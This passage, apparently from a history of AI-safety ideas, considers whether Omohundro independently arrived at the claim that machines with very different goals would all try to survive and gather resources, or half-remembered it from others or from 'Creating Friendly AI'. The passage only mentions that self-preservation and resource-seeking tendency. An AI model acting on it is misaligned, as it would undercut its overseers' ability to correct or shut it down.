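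A weaker version of the same explanation is harder to rule out. Omohundro might have heard in conversation that machines with very different goals would all try to survive and gather resources, forgotten where he heard it, and later reached the same conclusion while working on his theory, sincerely believing that he had discovered it. There would then be no borrowed terms and no citation, just as if he had never heard the idea from anyone. A draft from before the institute invited him would show that he did not get the idea through the Summit, but it would not show that he had never read *Creating Friendly AI*, which dates from June 2001.
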